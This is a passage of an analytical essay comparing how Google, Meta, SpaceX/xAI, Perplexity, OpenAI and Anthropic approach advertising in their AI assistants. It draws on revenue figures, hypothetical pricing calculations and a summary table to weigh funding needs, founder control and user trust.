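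Then the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit, found that DeepMind was looking for an executive to design advertising systems for the Gemini app. TecnoAndroid's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, an Italian summary of the investigation, says these systems would detect a user's interest in a product over several exchanges and match it to advertisers' offers. After the Bureau contacted Google, the job title changed from advertising to a vaguer phrase about revenue, but the duties stayed the same. Fraga (2026) reported the story in Brazil on 1 December in *Google prepara anúncios no Gemini e pode usar conversas para segmentar publicidade*. The job advertisement shows that Google is preparing for ads, but the company has given no launch date and could still decide against them.

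### Whether search income lets Google wait

Search ads brought in about half of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Google can therefore fund an app that shows no ads, much as Facebook covered WhatsApp's losses for years. OpenAI has no older business to cover ChatGPT's costs.

But Google can also lose that income when people use AI instead of ordinary search. Schindler told investors in October that AI Mode was earning less than ordinary search, and growth in search revenue had slowed to 12 percent, according to Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*. Suppose an ordinary search earns 10 cents, one in AI Mode earns 6 cents and a question in the Gemini app earns nothing. Revenue then falls by 8 percent if 20 of every 100 searches move to AI Mode, and by 20 percent if they move to the app instead.

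Google can afford to wait, then, as long as people use Gemini in addition to search. Some evidence suggests they do. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said commercial searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. This account also fits the order in which Google has introduced ads, because AI Mode replaces ordinary searches most directly.

Google announced the October expansion on the day it reported slower growth. The timing suggests share-price pressure, but Google had begun its tests 17 months earlier, and companies often save good news for results day. Google's restraint in the app was not a general objection to chatbot ads, since in 2025 it was already selling ads in other companies' chatbots, as eWeek's *Your AI Chatbot Conversations Might Include Ads Now Via Google* reported.

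### Meta AI and the ads around it

Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta. Ads brought in $63.1 billion of the $64.2 billion its apps earned in the third quarter of 2026. Meta AI is an assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and it also has its own app. In April 2025 Zuckerberg told investors he saw a large opportunity to show ads or product recommendations in Meta AI, once the company had spent time increasing its use.

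Meta found a way to profit from the conversations sooner. On 16 December 2025 it began using what people tell Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see in its other services. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics for this purpose. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, people who used the assistant could not opt out.

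Using chats this way doesn't raise ad load, since Meta can show the same number of ads and earn more from each. At its third-quarter rate, Meta earns about $250 billion a year from ads. If chats made those ads 1 percent more valuable, Meta would gain $2.5 billion a year, more than ChatGPT's ads were earning in November. The 1 percent is hypothetical, but it shows why Meta has less reason than OpenAI to put ads inside its assistant.

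In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can send emails and book travel. It has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta hopes it will bring in revenue beyond advertising, according to BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*. Meta expects to spend more than $130 billion this year on AI chips and other infrastructure.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up a Muse agent, and about a quarter of them use it on a given day. Zuckerberg called the agents "very compute intensive to run" and expects their cost efficiency to improve tenfold within a year, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*. Muse has tools that help small businesses plan and improve their ads, but neither the launch reports nor Meta's account of its third quarter mentions ads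 inside the assistant.

Cheaper computing would not necessarily keep ads out. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single company that chooses the quality of its chatbot, the amount of advertising and its subscription prices. When computing became cheaper, the company could improve the chatbot and show fewer ads per interaction. But if costs fell far enough, total ad revenue could rise, because a better chatbot made each remaining interaction with ads more valuable.

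Meta's shares rose more than 6 percent on the day Muse launched, according to Khaama Press' *Meta Launches ‘Muse’ AI Assistant as Shares Jump More Than 6%*. Investors wanted evidence that Meta's AI spending would produce revenue, and they seem to have welcomed subscriptions. Pressure to raise the share price therefore need not push a company towards ads in particular. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and some investors may have expected Muse to help Meta's advertising too.

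### Grok and the cost of computing

Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok and merged with his social network X in March 2025. That August, he told advertisers that xAI had focused on making Grok the best AI and would now turn to paying for its expensive processors. He thought the ideal moment to advertise a solution would be when someone asked Grok how to solve a problem. The Financial Times reported that marketers would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Brin and Page objected to hidden payment of this kind in 1998, although labels could make the payment visible.

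SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and has since gone public. Before the merger, Musk held about 42 percent of SpaceX's shares and almost 80 percent of its votes, according to press reports of regulatory filings. The merger and the listing will have changed both figures, but he very probably still has a majority of the votes unless he gave up his special voting rights.

The advertising products that X launched in 2026 help advertisers buy space on X, rather than placing ads in Grok's answers as Musk described. In July, X added Grok to the software that advertisers use to manage campaigns, according to Hutchinson's *X adds Grok-powered insights to Ads Manager* (2026). In August, it began letting advertisers run campaigns by chatting with Grok or with other companies' agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *X Ads goes agent-native,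 letting AI manage campaigns via chat* (2026).

SpaceX also pays for processors by renting them out. Its AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, and an operating profit of $431 million. Much of the growth came from renting data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to UA.News' *Гендиректор SpaceX Маск заявив про надто високі витрати на Grok Bot*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fortune report. But SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI equipment and buildings that quarter, more than twice the division's revenue.

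When SpaceX uses a processor to answer free users' questions, it cannot rent that processor to Anthropic, so ads in Grok would have to earn at least the lost rent. ChatGPT's ads were bringing in less than $2 a year per weekly user in November. Even paying users may not bring in enough. Grok Bot, an agent launched in August, had 800,000 paying users a week by early October, but Musk said its running costs were unacceptably high compared with its revenue.

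Musk's remarks to advertisers in 2025 are unusually direct evidence for funding pressure, since a founder with voting control said he was selling ads to cover the cost of computing. He did less to sell them after other money arrived, which fits the same explanation. But advertisers may also have been wary of Grok, which had produced posts praising Hitler a month before he spoke to them.

### Perplexity's retreat

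Perplexity runs an AI search engine that answers questions and cites web pages. Its investors include Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. Like most private companies, it doesn't publish how shareholder votes are divided. It began testing ads in the United States in November 2024 by letting brands sponsor suggested follow-up questions. Perplexity labelled these questions as sponsored and still wrote the answers itself. It said subscriptions alone would not bring in enough money to share with the publishers whose work it used.

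In April 2025, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that one purpose of the company's new web browser was to learn more about users so that it could sell highly personalized ads. By October, the company had stopped accepting new advertisers. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Perplexity had been phasing out ads because its executives feared that ads would make users doubt its answers.

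Some experimental evidence supports that fear. Ji and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which people trusted an AI less when it disclosed that a product they had asked about was advertised, because the AI then seemed less neutral. The ads in that experiment were closer to the product recommendations Musk described than to Perplexity's sponsored questions.

Perplexity also gave up very little money. Its ads earned only about $20,000 in the last quarter of 2024, according to the trade publication Adweek. The software directory page *Perplexity Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* lists Perplexity's paid plans as starting at $17 a month with yearly billing, or $204 a year. At ChatGPT's rate of less than $2 per user, one subscriber is worth more than 100 people who see ads. If ads put off even one potential subscriber for every 100 free users, Perplexity would lose money by showing them. Its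 retreat from ads, like Anthropic's pledge, fits both a real concern for trust and a calculation that ads would not pay.

A company that sells both ads and subscriptions can use ads to raise the price of its ad-free plan. Suppose a heavy user values that plan at $30 a month, and values a more limited $8 plan at $20 if it also has no ads. The $8 plan leaves her $12 better off, so the company can charge at most $18 for the better plan before she prefers the cheaper one. If ads reduce the value of the $8 plan to $15, she gains only $7 from it, and the company can charge $23 for the better plan, $5 more for the same ad-free service. In Ji and colleagues' model, ads can also fund useful service for people who would otherwise get none, so some free users gain while subscribers lose. The model has only one company, and competition would limit such price increases.

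### Six companies compared

The table also includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Its column on free use is rough because companies rarely publish how usage splits between free and paying customers.

| Company and product | Who controls it | Need for outside money | Free use | Ads in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: Gemini | Page and Brin, through their votes | Low, because search ads are very profitable | Free version; free share not published | None in the app; ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode |
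| Meta: Meta AI and Muse | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Low, because ads on its apps are very profitable | Free versions; free share not published | No reported ads in Muse; chats with Meta AI help target ads elsewhere |
| SpaceX: Grok | Musk, very probably with a majority of votes | Considerable, since AI spending far exceeds AI revenue | Free version; free share not published | Musk proposed ads in 2025; the 2026 launches are tools for advertisers |
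| Perplexity | Not public | High | Free plan; free share not published | Tested from 2024, then phased out |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | A nonprofit foundation | High | Most users pay nothing | On the free and Go plans, in about 90 countries |
| Anthropic: Claude | The founders, together with a trust | Lower since its listing, but with very large commitments | Free version; most revenue comes from usage fees | None, under a pledge it can withdraw |

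Founder control doesn't distinguish the companies that sell ads from those that don't. Page, Brin, Zuckerberg, Musk and Anthropic's founders all have votes that outside shareholders cannot easily overcome, yet their companies treat advertising in four different ways. A company's need for money is a somewhat better predictor of whether it sells ads. OpenAI has a very large free audience, a great need for capital and no older business to cover its costs, and it has gone furthest in putting ads inside an assistant. Perplexity also needs investors' money but dropped its ads, perhaps because its audience was too small to make them worthwhile.

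OpenAI defends its ads as a way to pay for free access. Benji Shomair, its vice president of monetization, said the company's mission "actually requires [us] to build an ad business", according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. Gemini has reached a billion people without ads of its own, but Google pays for it largely with ads in another product, so it hardly shows that free access is possible without advertising.

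Rivals can also benefit from refusing ads. After Anthropic mocked ads in chatbots during the Super Bowl, daily downloads of Claude peaked at about 225,000 in mid-February, up from about 63,000 in January, according to estimates that AdExchanger reported. The rise suggests that a company can compete for users by keeping ads out, although some people may have downloaded Claude for other reasons or not kept using it.

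Observing six companies for about two years is not enough to establish what causes these differences. If each of the four explanations is either present or absent at a company, there are 16 possible combinations. Six companies can cover at most six of them, so several explanations will fit the table equally well. The companies also watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Hassabis ruled out ads in Gemini in the same month that OpenAI announced its test, and Anthropic made its pledge days before ChatGPT's first ads. Two years is also a short time in this business, since WhatsApp went 11 years without ads after Facebook bought it.
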